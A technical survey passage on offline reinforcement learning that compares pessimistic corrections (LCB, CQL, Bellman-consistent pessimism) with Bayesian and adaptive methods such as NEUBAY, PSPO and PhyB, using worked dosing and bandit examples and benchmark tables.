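Under the LCB rule, C's lower bound is minus infinity unless something limits how bad an option can be. If the same floor applies to every option, C can at best tie with the others, because their bounds can't fall below the floor either. C wins only if someone can guarantee that C in particular has a value above A's 0.23. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) uses a lower-bound version of value iteration as a baseline on small grid games and gives unrecorded state-action pairs the lowest possible total reward.

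CQL pushes C's value down to the floor the programmer has set. Adding C also changes the comparison between A and B. A uniform distribution now puts only a third of its weight on each option, so B's penalty falls from 0.60 to 0.38, and A leads by only 0.533 to 0.517. Adding a second option with no data lowers B's penalty to 0.28, and CQL then picks B over A. The soft-maximum version is less sensitive to untried options because it puts less weight on an option as its value falls.

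### What each correction depends on

Here $k$ is the number of options, $n$ is the number of records for an option, $\mu_0$ and $\tau^2$ are the prior's mean and variance, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

| | Posterior mean | LCB | CQL, uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount removed | $(\hat v - \mu_0)/(1+n\tau^2)$ | $\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)/n}$ | $\alpha\big(\tfrac{1}{k\,\times\,\text{share}} - 1\big)$ |
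| More records, same proportions | Falls roughly as $1/n$ | Falls as $1/\sqrt n$ | No change |
| More options | Same factor, but more comes off the winner | Grows slowly | Falls if the new options have no records |
| Narrower prior | Grows | No change | No change |
| Larger share, same count | No change | No change | Falls, and can turn into a bonus |

Selection bias grows with the number of options, $k$, and so does the amount that shrinkage removes. The shrinkage factor doesn't contain $k$, but it multiplies the winner's estimate, which grows with $k$. If each option has one record and $\tau = 1$, the factor is 0.5. The highest of ten estimates then averages 2.18, and shrinkage removes 1.09. The highest of a thousand averages 4.58, and shrinkage removes 2.29. In both cases the amount removed equals the average overestimate. The LCB margin also grows, from 3.26 to 4.45.

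### Penalties that add up over many steps

Suppose treatment lasts ten days, and the hospital must commit to either A or B for all ten. Each day has its own 100 records for A and four for B, with the same averages as before. One day's treatment doesn't affect the next day's state.

Stepwise penalties have to cover 20 estimates, which raises the multiplier to $\sqrt{2\ln 400} = 3.46$. A margin for each whole policy has to cover only two totals, so its multiplier stays at 2.72.

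| Allowance for error | A throughout | B throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| A penalty on each day | 1.54 | −8.31 |
| One margin per policy | 4.14 | 4.71 |

The two methods pick different policies. Ten equal penalties add up to ten times one penalty, but the standard error of a sum of ten independent errors is only $\sqrt{10}$ times that of one. The stepwise value of −8.31 corresponds to all ten of B's averages being too high by a full margin, which has a probability below $10^{-35}$. Under the standard normal prior, choosing B throughout is the better policy with probability 0.94.

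The advantage of policy-level margins disappears if the hospital can make a new choice each day. There are then 1,024 policies, so the multiplier rises to 4.46, and choosing A every day wins again, by 3.59 to 1.95.

Stepwise penalties can also assume worst cases that contradict each other. Suppose the records show that a drug's low and high doses average 0.6 a day, but not which dose is better. The low dose is worth $0.6 + e$ a day and the high dose $0.6 - e$, where $e$ is between −0.2 and 0.2 and is the same every day. A low dose on day 1 and a high dose on day 2 are worth 1.2 in total, whatever $e$ is. With stepwise penalties, the plan's estimated value is only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which requires $e$ to be −0.2 on day 1 and +0.2 on day 2. A second drug with a known value of 0.5 a day, or 1.0 in total, then looks better, and choosing it loses 0.2.

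Jiang and Xie compare PEVI to classical methods for robust decision processes, which usually treat the uncertainty about each state-action pair as independent of the rest. This assumption lets the algorithm work backward one step at a time, but it rules out any link between errors at different steps.

In one experiment, accumulated penalties clearly made the policy worse. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* multiplied a Hoeffding penalty by constants from 0 to 2. On grid games without randomness, every constant gave an optimal policy. On FrozenLake, where a walker on slippery ice must reach a goal without falling into a hole, 0.1 worked best, and a large constant produced a policy worse than random moves. Only a handful of the thousands of recorded moves reached the goal, so the penalty on those moves far outweighed the reward. The holes may have made this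 worse, because an episode that ends in one incurs no further penalties.

Penalties can also accumulate within one Q-value. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes LCB-Q, a version of Q-learning that subtracts a penalty at every update, and stresses that its efficiency depends on both the penalty and the learning rate. For a single decision with a learning rate of $1/i$ and a penalty of $\beta/\sqrt i$ at the $i$-th record, the final estimate is the average reward minus the average penalty. The average penalty approaches $2\beta/\sqrt n$, twice what an LCB rule with the same $\beta$ would subtract.

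### Pessimism about the starting state only

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate penalties with a single lower bound on the policy's value at the initial state. It scores each policy $\pi$ as follows.

1. Take a class of candidate Q-functions, and measure how far each candidate $f$ violates the bootstrapping equation under $\pi$ on the recorded data. Call this violation $\mathcal E(f,\pi)$.
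2. Keep every candidate with a violation of at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Score $\pi$ by the lowest value that any remaining candidate gives it in the starting state $s_0$.

The method then chooses the policy with the highest score:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{f:\,\mathcal E(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon} f(s_0,\pi).$$

$\mathcal E(f,\pi)$ is the average squared gap between $f(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, minus the smallest average squared gap that any function in the class achieves against the same targets. Without this subtraction, even the true Q-function would appear to violate the Bellman equation when rewards or next states are random.

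The guarantee resembles the one for a single choice. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of $\pi$ at the start, and let $L(\pi)$ and $U(\pi)$ be the lowest and highest starting values among the remaining candidates. If the true Q-function of every policy is among them, then for any $\pi$

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - \big[U(\pi)-L(\pi)\big].$$

So the regret relative to $\pi$ is at most the disagreement about $\pi$'s starting value. Disagreement about intermediate states does not increase this bound if it cancels along the path. In the dosing example, if the class encodes that doses work the same way on both days, every candidate uses a single $e$. The plan with one dose of each kind then has the highest score, 1.2.

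This approach helps less with the ten-day choice, where it amounts to drawing an ellipsoid around the 20 recorded averages. If the ellipsoid is large enough to contain all the true values with 95% probability, choosing A throughout has a value of 3.23 and choosing B throughout has a value of 0.14. These values are less extreme than the stepwise ones, but A's is still higher.

Xie and colleagues assume only that their function class is Bellman complete and can represent the Q-functions, whereas PEVI's analysis requires the class to contain the backup of any function, including functions outside the class. When the values are linear in $d$ features and there are few actions, their bound guarantees the same accuracy as Jin and colleagues' with about $d$ times less data. Their bound also has separate terms for cases that the data cover and cases that they don't, and it holds for every way of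 dividing the two, so users don't have to set the coverage threshold that some earlier algorithms required.

They do have to set $\varepsilon$, which now controls the amount of pessimism. The theorem uses

$$\varepsilon = \frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

plus an allowance for functions that the class can't represent exactly. With 1,000 candidate functions, 1,000 policies, values between 0 and 1, 95% confidence and 10,000 records, this is 0.23. A candidate could then violate the bootstrapping equation by 0.48 in a typical record and still remain, so the set excludes very little.

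Scoring every policy is also impractical. A faster version minimises $f(s_0,\pi) + \lambda\,\mathcal E(f,\pi)$ for the current policy, shifts the policy towards actions that the resulting $f$ rates highly, and repeats. A smaller $\lambda$ makes $f$ more pessimistic. The bound in its general guarantee shrinks only as $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the slow version. Jiang and Xie add that neural network implementations break this guarantee because they still estimate values by bootstrapping, which makes it hard for pessimism at the start to influence the estimates for later steps.

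*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) obtains a similar lower bound for linear values by shifting the regression weights. At each step the weights may move a limited amount from their best fit, and the program finds the combination of shifts that gives the policy the lowest starting value. The Q-function stays linear, which keeps the calculation tractable, but the user must still choose the limits on the shifts. Zanette and colleagues warn that limits that are too tight fail to correct for poor coverage, and that overly loose ones lead to policies that underperform.

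### The shape of the confidence set

With only A and B to choose from, the LCB rule considers a rectangle of possible values around the two recorded averages, while Bellman-consistent pessimism considers an ellipse. A 95% ellipse contains all the pairs with

$$100\,(v_A-0.5)^2 + 4\,(v_B-0.9)^2 \le 5.99.$$

In the rectangle's worst corner, both options are at their lowest at once, so a rule based on the rectangle never gains from mixing them. The ellipse excludes that corner, so a rule based on it can raise the lower bound by mixing. Giving B to about 10% of patients and A to the rest has a lower bound of 0.29, compared with 0.26 for A alone. Buckman and colleagues also observe that the best pessimistic policy is often a random mixture.

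Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, study the effect of the shape when a single decision's expected reward is linear in $d$ features, with unknown weights $\theta$. Write $\hat\theta$ for the regression estimate and $\Sigma$ for the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records, where $\phi$ is the feature vector. Their sets have the form

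$$\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\big\|_p \le \beta/2 .$$

At $p=2$ the set is an ellipsoid and the rule is Bellman-consistent pessimism. At $p=\infty$ it is a box, and if every state-action pair has its own feature, the rule is the LCB rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

$$d^{1/p}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(d/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_s[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))]\Big\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

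The vector inside the norm measures how badly the data cover each direction of feature space that the best policy relies on. Suppose there are 100 features and only one direction matters. The ellipsoid's bound is then ten times the box's, and reducing it to the same level takes 100 times as much data. If all 100 directions matter equally, the two bounds are the same. Li and colleagues prove that the box is the only shape in the family that is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for every class of problems defined by a limit on one of these norms.

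Those logarithms matter. In 100 dimensions, an exact 95% ellipsoid extends 11.2 standard errors in every direction, while an exact box extends 3.5 along each axis and 34.8 along its diagonal. Each shape is therefore about three times as pessimistic as the other on the problems that suit it least, but the box's advantage along the axes grows faster with dimension than the ellipsoid's advantage along the diagonal.

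The box also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the features leaves the problem unchanged but can change the box's measure of difficulty by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. In simulations with 100 features, Li and colleagues placed the true weights along one axis, which made the problem easy by the box's measure but did not help the ellipsoid rule. After a random rotation, the two measures of difficulty were about equal. Using a box therefore amounts to assuming that the given features, rather than mixtures of them, are the directions that matter.

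PEVI fits this framework only if the worst-case weights may differ from state to state. It therefore averages the uncertainty of each state. The result can be much larger than the bound above, which takes the uncertainty of the average and so lets errors in different states cancel. However, PEVI's guarantee holds for any mix of patients. If a hospital relies on errors cancelling between two groups of patients and then sees only one group, those errors no longer cancel.

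### Choosing the weight before seeing the averages

A hospital can set the penalty from what it knows before looking at any outcomes. If the counts are again 100 and four, and each true value has a normal prior with a standard deviation of one, the average regret of the LCB rule depends on its multiplier and on how well the hospital expects the rarely used option B to perform.

| LCB multiplier | Same prior mean for A and B | B's prior mean lower by 1 |
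|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| 0.33 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| 2.72 | 0.155 | 0.080 |

If the prior means are equal, average regret is lowest with no penalty. If B's prior mean is lower by 1, the best multiplier is about 0.33. The 95% multiplier of 2.72 would be best only if the hospital expected B to be worse by 8.4, which is more than eight times the standard deviation of the true values.

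A hospital that wants an assured result would choose A instead. With the original records, the posterior standard deviation is 0.10 for A and 0.45 for B, so A has the higher assured value at any confidence level above 74%.

An oversized penalty does less harm if policies are judged by their improvement over current practice. Jiang and Xie describe a method that chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy, across a set of possible worlds. The reference policy's improvement over itself is always zero, so the chosen policy is never worse than the reference as long as the set contains the true world. With current practice as the reference, too much pessimism leaves it in place, instead of producing a policy worse than chance as in FrozenLake.

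The best weight may also depend on what happens after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picked one optimistic and one pessimistic policy from each of four pools of policies trained on data from simulated running and hopping robots, then trained both for 100,000 more steps online. Which kind was preferable depended on the online task, which was not yet known when the choice had to be made.

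### Why tuning on the same data brings selection back

Many users would rather try several weights and keep the one that works best. Offline, they can judge a weight only by the estimated value of the policy it produces. If they compute that estimate from the training data without a penalty, a weight of zero always wins, because it reduces to the greedy rule, which picks the option with the highest estimate. In the example, every weight below 1 selects B, with an estimate of 0.90, and every weight above 1 selects A, with an estimate of 0.50.

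Using held-out records removes this certainty, but the problem remains. Suppose half the data are used for training and the other half, with 50 records of A and two of B, for validation. Suppose also that the true values are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and that training with a small penalty led to B and with a large one to A. The small penalty then scores higher on the validation data 24% of the time. The greedy rule would have picked B only 16% of the time if applied to all the records.

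Trying more weights increases the bias. If 20 weights lead to 20 equally good policies with independent validation errors, the selected policy's estimate is too high by 1.87 standard errors on average. Policies from similar weights share much of their error, so the actual bias is usually smaller. *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024) documents this bias in experiments with logged bandit data, where automatic tuning often selected settings whose performance it had greatly overestimated.

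Kumar and colleagues set CQL's budget by watching the predicted Q-values on recorded actions, which avoids comparing policy values. With a budget of 2, $\alpha$ sometimes rose into the millions and Q-values fell to around minus a million. With a budget of 10, Q-values for some tasks with human demonstrations grew past a million. This check ruled out settings that had plainly failed, but stable Q-values can't be used to tell which of the remaining settings gives the best policy.

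Choosing between Q-functions is hard even with good coverage. Jiang and Xie consider two candidates, one of them exactly right, and point out that most standard methods can't identify the correct one without another class of functions that can represent the candidates' backups. Fitted Q-evaluation, a common way to estimate the value of a finished policy, also has settings that need tuning.

They also describe a method that avoids the extra class. It rounds both candidates' values to a grid and groups state-action pairs that have the same two rounded values. For values between 0 and 1 and a grid of 0.1, this gives about 100 groups, however many states there are. The method then estimates values for the grouped problem and checks which candidate they match. It needs data that cover every grouped problem well, a condition that is hard to interpret, and it helps only if one of the candidates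 is close to correct.

Users can also subtract a margin from the validation estimates, which would make B less likely to be chosen because of two lucky records. But this margin needs a multiplier too, and tuning that on the validation data would cause the same bias.

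## Training without a penalty: posterior averages and adaptation after deployment

Every rule so far has produced a policy that stays the same once it is in use. But a hospital that starts giving the high dose will see who survives and can go back to the low dose, and being able to adapt in this way changes the value of an untried action.

Suppose the low dose saves 50% of the ward's sicker patients. The doctors think there is a 25% chance that the untried high dose saves 95% of them and a 75% chance that it saves 30%. The posterior mean survival rate for the high dose is 46%, so the low dose is better for a single patient. Now suppose the doctors treat two patients in turn and give the first the high dose. If that patient survives, the posterior mean for the high dose rises to 63% and the second patient gets it too. If the first patient dies, the posterior mean falls to 32% and the second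 patient gets the low dose. The expected number of survivors is 0.46 + 0.46 × 0.63 + 0.54 × 0.50 = 1.02, compared with 1.00 if both patients get the low dose.

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives the best average result only if the choice is final. When more decisions follow, the outcome of a trial improves those later decisions. A penalty for scarce data discourages such trials, because it lowers the high dose's score for the same uncertainty that makes the dose worth trying.

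### Missing data as something the policy cannot see

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, extend this reasoning to tasks with many steps. A dataset usually leaves several worlds possible, and a prior turns it into a posterior $P(m\mid\mathcal D)$ over those worlds. They rate a policy by its average value,

$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb E_{m\sim P(m\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big],$$

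where the worst-case rule would take the minimum over $m$.

Maximising this average is like playing a game in which someone draws a world from the posterior before each episode and doesn't tell the player which one it is. This makes the problem partially observable, even though the player sees the state. A policy needs only the current state in a known environment, but here it also needs memory, because what has happened since the start of the episode is evidence about which world it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy generally depends on this history, and that in some problems the best memoryless policy does far worse. The policy doesn't have to store the full history, because the current state and an updated probability for each world are enough.

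In one of their examples, a robot must leave a room through one of four doors. A picture shows which door is unlocked, but the robot learned to read such pictures from limited data and sometimes misreads one. A memoryless policy is in the same state after trying a locked door as before, so it may keep pushing at that door for the rest of the episode. Making the policy more pessimistic doesn't solve this, but letting it remember the failed attempt does.

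The algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of Q-functions to represent the possible worlds and gives the policy each one's current weight as an extra input. After every step, it reduces the weight of any Q-function whose value for the last action doesn't match the reward and next state that followed. In the door task, this policy often succeeded even when only one member of the ensemble had classified the picture correctly. A policy built on lower confidence bounds did badly in those cases, because a member that is wrong can lower the estimated value of the right door.

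APE-V also solved more new video-game mazes than a conservative version of the same method, 79% to 75% after training on 1,000 mazes and 31% to 23% after training on 200. Its gains on D4RL's simulated robots were small. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that these datasets seldom leave several clearly different possibilities to choose between. Each Q-function in the D4RL test came from SAC-N, which relies on the lowest estimate in an ensemble, so the comparison measures the effect of adding memory to a pessimistic method.

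### One arm with records and one without

Ni and colleagues, who proved that forbidding unrecorded actions amounts to a worst-case rule, also developed a method without a penalty, called NEUBAY for "neutral Bayesian". They introduce it with a two-armed bandit whose arms each give a reward of 1 or 0. All of the data come from the first arm, which gives 1 half the time. After training, the agent makes 100 choices in a row and sees each reward.

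Each neural network in an ensemble fitted to the data serves as one possible world. The networks' predictions are close for the first arm but differ roughly ten times as much for the second. A large enough penalty on these differences makes the agent choose the first arm every time. The agent without a penalty trains on worlds drawn from the ensemble and learns to try the second arm briefly before settling on one arm. In tests, this agent did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the second arm was worse than the first, and much better when the second arm was better.

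A simple plan shows why the gains exceed the losses. The agent tries the second arm ten times, keeps it if at least six attempts pay, and otherwise returns to the first arm. If the second arm pays 20% of the time, the plan earns 46.8 on average over the 100 choices, compared with 50 for always choosing the first arm. If it pays 80% of the time, the plan earns 79.1. The plan's average over a uniform prior on the second arm's payoff probability is 60.2.

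The networks in the ensemble predict different rates for the second arm because they extrapolate differently, so their design and random starting weights act as the prior. If every network had predicted a rate below 50%, training would have given the agent no reason to try the second arm.

### Why longer simulations reduce overestimation

For tasks with many steps, NEUBAY trains 100 networks on the data to predict the next state and reward. It then trains the policy largely on *rollouts*, which are simulated sequences of steps that continue from a recorded history. Each rollout uses a single network throughout. If the network changed at every step, what the policy had learned about the simulated environment would no longer apply, and its memory would be of little use.

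Removing the penalty brings back the original danger that the Q-function overvalues actions outside the data. NEUBAY's main defence is the length of its rollouts. After $H$ simulated steps, the training target for the first action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H\, Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}),$$

where $\hat r$ is a simulated reward and $\hat h$ the history so far. Only the last term uses a Q-value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 100 in that Q-value adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512. The target then depends mostly on the simulated rewards, so the method needs models that stay accurate over hundreds of steps.

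Most earlier methods kept rollouts short because small prediction errors compound. NEUBAY limits these errors in two ways. Layer normalisation, a standard rescaling inside each network, caps how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions for one simulated running robot diverged after about ten steps. NEUBAY also measures how much the 100 networks disagree about each simulated state and action, and stops the rollout when the disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. It then uses the Q-value of the state just reached to estimate the total reward from the rest of the episode.

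Stopping rollouts earlier made the results much worse. On 12 D4RL datasets for running, hopping and walking robots, the average score was 80.1 with the standard limit. It fell to 69.6 when Ni and colleagues set the limit at the 99.9th percentile of recorded disagreement, to 45.1 at the 99th and to 22.5 at the 90th. The failed runs had estimated values far above their actual returns. Shorter rollouts rely less on the models but more on bootstrapping, which was the larger source of error here.

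### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with a wide range of published methods. Each row below shows the other method with the highest average, though the last two rows consider only methods that also learn a model of the environment.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking robots (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| The same robots, narrower data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
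| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had a lower average in every group but achieved the best mean score yet on seven datasets. Three of those gains were statistically significant. The largest were from 74.1 to 91.3 on cloned data for a robot hand with a pen, and from 95.5 to 106.4 on medium-quality walking data. On three of the seven, the margin was below two points.

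NEUBAY's performance depended more on the kind of data than on the kind of robot. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. The low-quality result fits the bandit example, since poor data are more likely to have missed the best actions. NEUBAY seems to do worse on narrow data because the networks learn too little to simulate the task well.

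Adding a small penalty for disagreement to NEUBAY had little effect on its average score on the D4RL robot tasks, but strong penalties lowered the average from 80.1 to 73.1 and then 57.4. The right penalty, however, raised the score on one hopping dataset from 54.2 to 105.8 and on human demonstrations with the pen from 20.8 to 35.9, though the two datasets needed different amounts. In the mazes, every penalty tested made the results much worse.

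On the robot tasks, memory helped less than the bandit problem suggests. A version of NEUBAY given only the current state averaged 75.8 on the D4RL robots, compared with 80.1 with memory, and did slightly better than the full method on the NeoRL robots. For most of these tasks, the results support long rollouts more than they support adaptation after deployment. But in the four mazes where NEUBAY scored at all, removing memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

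Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is common on these benchmarks, and the rival methods' settings were chosen the same way.

### Whether the cut-off is pessimism by another name

When NEUBAY cuts off a rollout at an unfamiliar action, it doesn't subtract a penalty. The action keeps its simulated reward, and the Q-function estimates the return from everything afterwards, which may well be too high. Ni and colleagues claim only to avoid *explicit* conservatism, meaning pessimism added on purpose, and the cut-off is consistent with that claim.

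The cut-off does limit what the policy can learn. In the bandit, the networks disagreed about the untried arm ten times as much as about the recorded one. Ni and colleagues did not use the cut-off there. If they had, every rollout would have ended as soon as the agent pulled the untried arm, and the agent could never have practised what to do after seeing the result. The full method can learn to explore actions if the networks disagree about them no more than they do at some point in the data. For other actions, it relies on the Q-function's estimate, with no simulated experience to correct it. Using a large share of real data in training also limits the method's reliance on the models, and a slow learning rate for the memory network curbs overestimation.

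### Weighting models by their agreement with the value estimates

PSPO (posterior sampling-based policy optimisation) makes a stronger claim. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, call it "pessimism-free". It uses ten learned models of the environment and repeatedly changes their weights. For each model $T$, it compares the current Q-values with the targets that $T$ implies on a batch of $b$ state-action pairs:

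$$F(T) = \frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[Q(s_j,a_j) - r(s_j,a_j) - \gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim T}V(s')\Big]^2, \qquad P(T)\propto e^{-\beta F(T)}.$$

Lin and colleagues call $P$ a generalised posterior, but a model gains weight by agreeing with the current Q-function, even if the Q-function is wrong. The score does not compare the model's predictions with recorded next states, which are used only when the models are first trained.

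Suppose one model predicts 95% survival for the ward's sicker patients on the high dose, another predicts 30%, and the Q-value starts at 0.95. The models' scores are 0 and 0.65² = 0.42, so at $\beta = 1$ their weights are 60% and 40%, and the next target is 0.69. With further updates the weights even out and the Q-value settles at the plain average, 0.625. If survival counts as 100 points instead of 1, the second model's score is 4,225 and the first model gets almost all the weight. The Q-value then settles at 95 if it starts above 62.5 and at 30 if it starts below, although both models fit the records equally well. The proof that PSPO converges to a single solution therefore requires $\beta$ and the disagreement between models to be small.

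The weights did become concentrated in practice. On three datasets for a running robot, the weights on the ten models had the same entropy as equal weights on 1.3 to 2.0 models. On hopping data from medium and expert policies, the equivalent number was about seven. PSPO's general objective also draws a new model at every simulated step, and its policy depends only on the current state, so the policy averages over possible environments but does not learn to identify which one it is in.

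PSPO's second safeguard is a penalty of $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's action probabilities depart from those of a reference policy $\mu$. Lin and colleagues describe $\mu$ as the behaviour policy. For given Q-values, the best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha} \;=\; \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - \alpha\ln\frac{1}{\mu(a\mid s)}}{\alpha}\right).$$

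This is the same as subtracting $\alpha\ln(1/\mu)$ from every Q-value before choosing an action. An action in 4 of 104 records loses $3.3\alpha$, while the action in the other 100 loses $0.04\alpha$. As with CQL, collecting 100 times as many records in the same proportions would change neither amount. An action with no records has $\mu = 0$, and the policy never takes it.

The term "pessimism-free" describes PSPO's value estimates but not its choice of actions. Lin and colleagues support the term by showing that the models' predicted returns stay above the actual returns during training, which rules out systematic underestimation. But PSPO still favors common actions over rare ones with the same estimated value, and its performance depends on this preference. Removing the reference policy lowered scores by 5% to 79%, depending on the dataset, and weighting all models equally lowered them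 by 2% to 68%.

### Building pessimism into the belief

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, June 2026), which shares its first author with PSPO, introduces a method called PhyB. It also starts from an ensemble of possible worlds, but it shifts the belief towards the bad ones. For each state and action, PhyB works as follows.

1. Draw $N = 10$ models from a larger pool.
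2. For each model, compute the expected Q-value $q_i$ of the next state and action.
3. Keep the $k = 5$ models with the lowest values.
4. Average those values with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$, so that lower values count for more.

Suppose ten models estimate the survival rate for an untried dose at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Their plain average is 50%, but PhyB's value at $\lambda = 0.33$ is 19%. For a recorded dose on which the estimates are nearly equal, PhyB's value would be close to the average. The reduction therefore comes from disagreement between the models, as in a confidence margin, and does not require estimating how often the behaviour policy took the action.

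The result can exceed the true return even when the true world is in the ensemble, although Lin, Wang and Zheng state that it is a strict lower bound in that case. If the true rate in the example is 5%, the ensemble contains the truth, but PhyB's 19% is too high. Their theorem itself includes an allowance of $\lambda\gamma\ln k/(1-\gamma)$, which is 53 at these settings and $\gamma = 0.99$.

A mild version of the idea also worked best in their experiments. Keeping the lowest five of 12 models gave scores of 112.6, 108.2 and 106.4 on the medium-expert data for the hopping, walking and running robots. Using five models and keeping them all gave 119.9, 118.0 and 113.9, the best result for every robot. This version still gives lower values more weight, but it doesn't discard the higher ones.

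### How the methods compare on the same data

The next table shows published scores averaged over the three D4RL robots. VIPO, the strongest alternative to NEUBAY on these datasets, penalises inconsistent value estimates. The figures for VIPO and NEUBAY come from Ni and colleagues, and the others come from the PSPO and PhyB papers.

| Source of the data | CQL | VIPO | PhyB | NEUBAY | PSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
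| Random policy | 14.0 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 30.6 |
| Medium policy | 62.8 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 79.7 | 97.2 |
| Experience up to medium level | 69.5 | 95.1 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Medium and expert policies | 100.3 | 113.6 | 112.8 | 115.0 | 112.9 |
| All 12 datasets | 61.6 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 84.0 |

All four newer methods score far higher than CQL and close to one another. The two with explicit pessimism (VIPO and PhyB) are not consistently better or worse than the other two. NEUBAY's low score in the second row is due to the hopping dataset on which adding a penalty nearly doubled its score. On a larger set of 18 datasets, PSPO averages 91.2 and PhyB 91.0. The papers differ in how they tuned settings and how many training runs they averaged, so gaps of a few points mean little.

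These scores do not test the main argument for dropping the penalty. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that offline benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves as it interacts with the environment. They propose adding the rewards from several consecutive episodes, with memory carried from one to the next, and testing in changed environments as well as the original one. They also accept that some conservatism may still be necessary and list overestimation as a major obstacle once it is relaxed.

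### How many decisions follow deployment

The case for a trial is stronger when more decisions will follow it. On the ward, the high dose is worth giving to a single patient only if the chance that it saves 95% of patients rather than 30% is above 31%. With two patients, a chance of 23% is enough. With 100 patients, the doctors could give the high dose to the first five, keep it if at least four survive, and otherwise return to the low dose. This plan saves more lives on average than giving everyone the low dose if the chance is above 3.5%. On average, it saves 44 more lives if the high dose saves 95% of patients and 1.6 fewer if it saves 30%.

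*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) analyses the same shift without a prior. The learner starts with $N$ offline records from a bandit with $k$ arms, including $n_{\min}$ records of the least-recorded arm. It then makes $T$ further choices and updates its averages after each. The table gives the worst-case total regret, omitting constants and logarithms.

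| Choices after deployment | LCB | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ | $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ |
| $N$ | $N/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ | $\sqrt{kN}$ |
| Many more than $N$ | $T/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ | $\sqrt{kT}$ |

Xiao and colleagues found that LCB and UCB perform equally well for a single choice. As choices continue, LCB's regret can grow in proportion to $T$. If the best arm has few records and a low average, LCB may never pick it, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake. UCB keeps returning to uncertain arms, and its regret grows only with the square root of $T$.

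In the short run, LCB has a better guarantee than UCB relative to the behaviour policy, which matters to a hospital that must not do worse than its current practice. With 100 records of one arm and four of the other, the bound on the loss from one choice, relative to the behaviour policy, is of order 0.12 for LCB and 0.5 for UCB. If the records are spread evenly, or if $T$ is much larger than $N$, UCB has better guarantees on both measures.

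Sentenac and colleagues combine the two rules in an algorithm called OTO (offline to online). It keeps a budget for exploration, picking UCB's arm when the budget is positive and LCB's arm otherwise. Each LCB choice adds a fixed amount to the budget. When the learner knows how many choices remain, it can also spend in advance what those choices would add. A setting $\alpha$ controls how generous the budget is. When $\alpha$ is zero, the algorithm is LCB, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches UCB.

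Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, arm A averages 0.5 over 100 records, and arm B averages 0.9 over four. At 95% confidence, OTO's lower bounds are 0.36 for A and 0.22 for B. With $\alpha = 0.1$, OTO picks A every time if it will make four or fewer choices, and starts with B if it will make five or more. With $\alpha = 1$, it picks B even if it will make only one choice. The switch from pessimism to exploration depends on $\alpha$ as well as on the number of choices, $T$. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the paper's experiments. A learner that doesn't know $T$ can start by assuming it is two and double the assumed number each time it reaches it.

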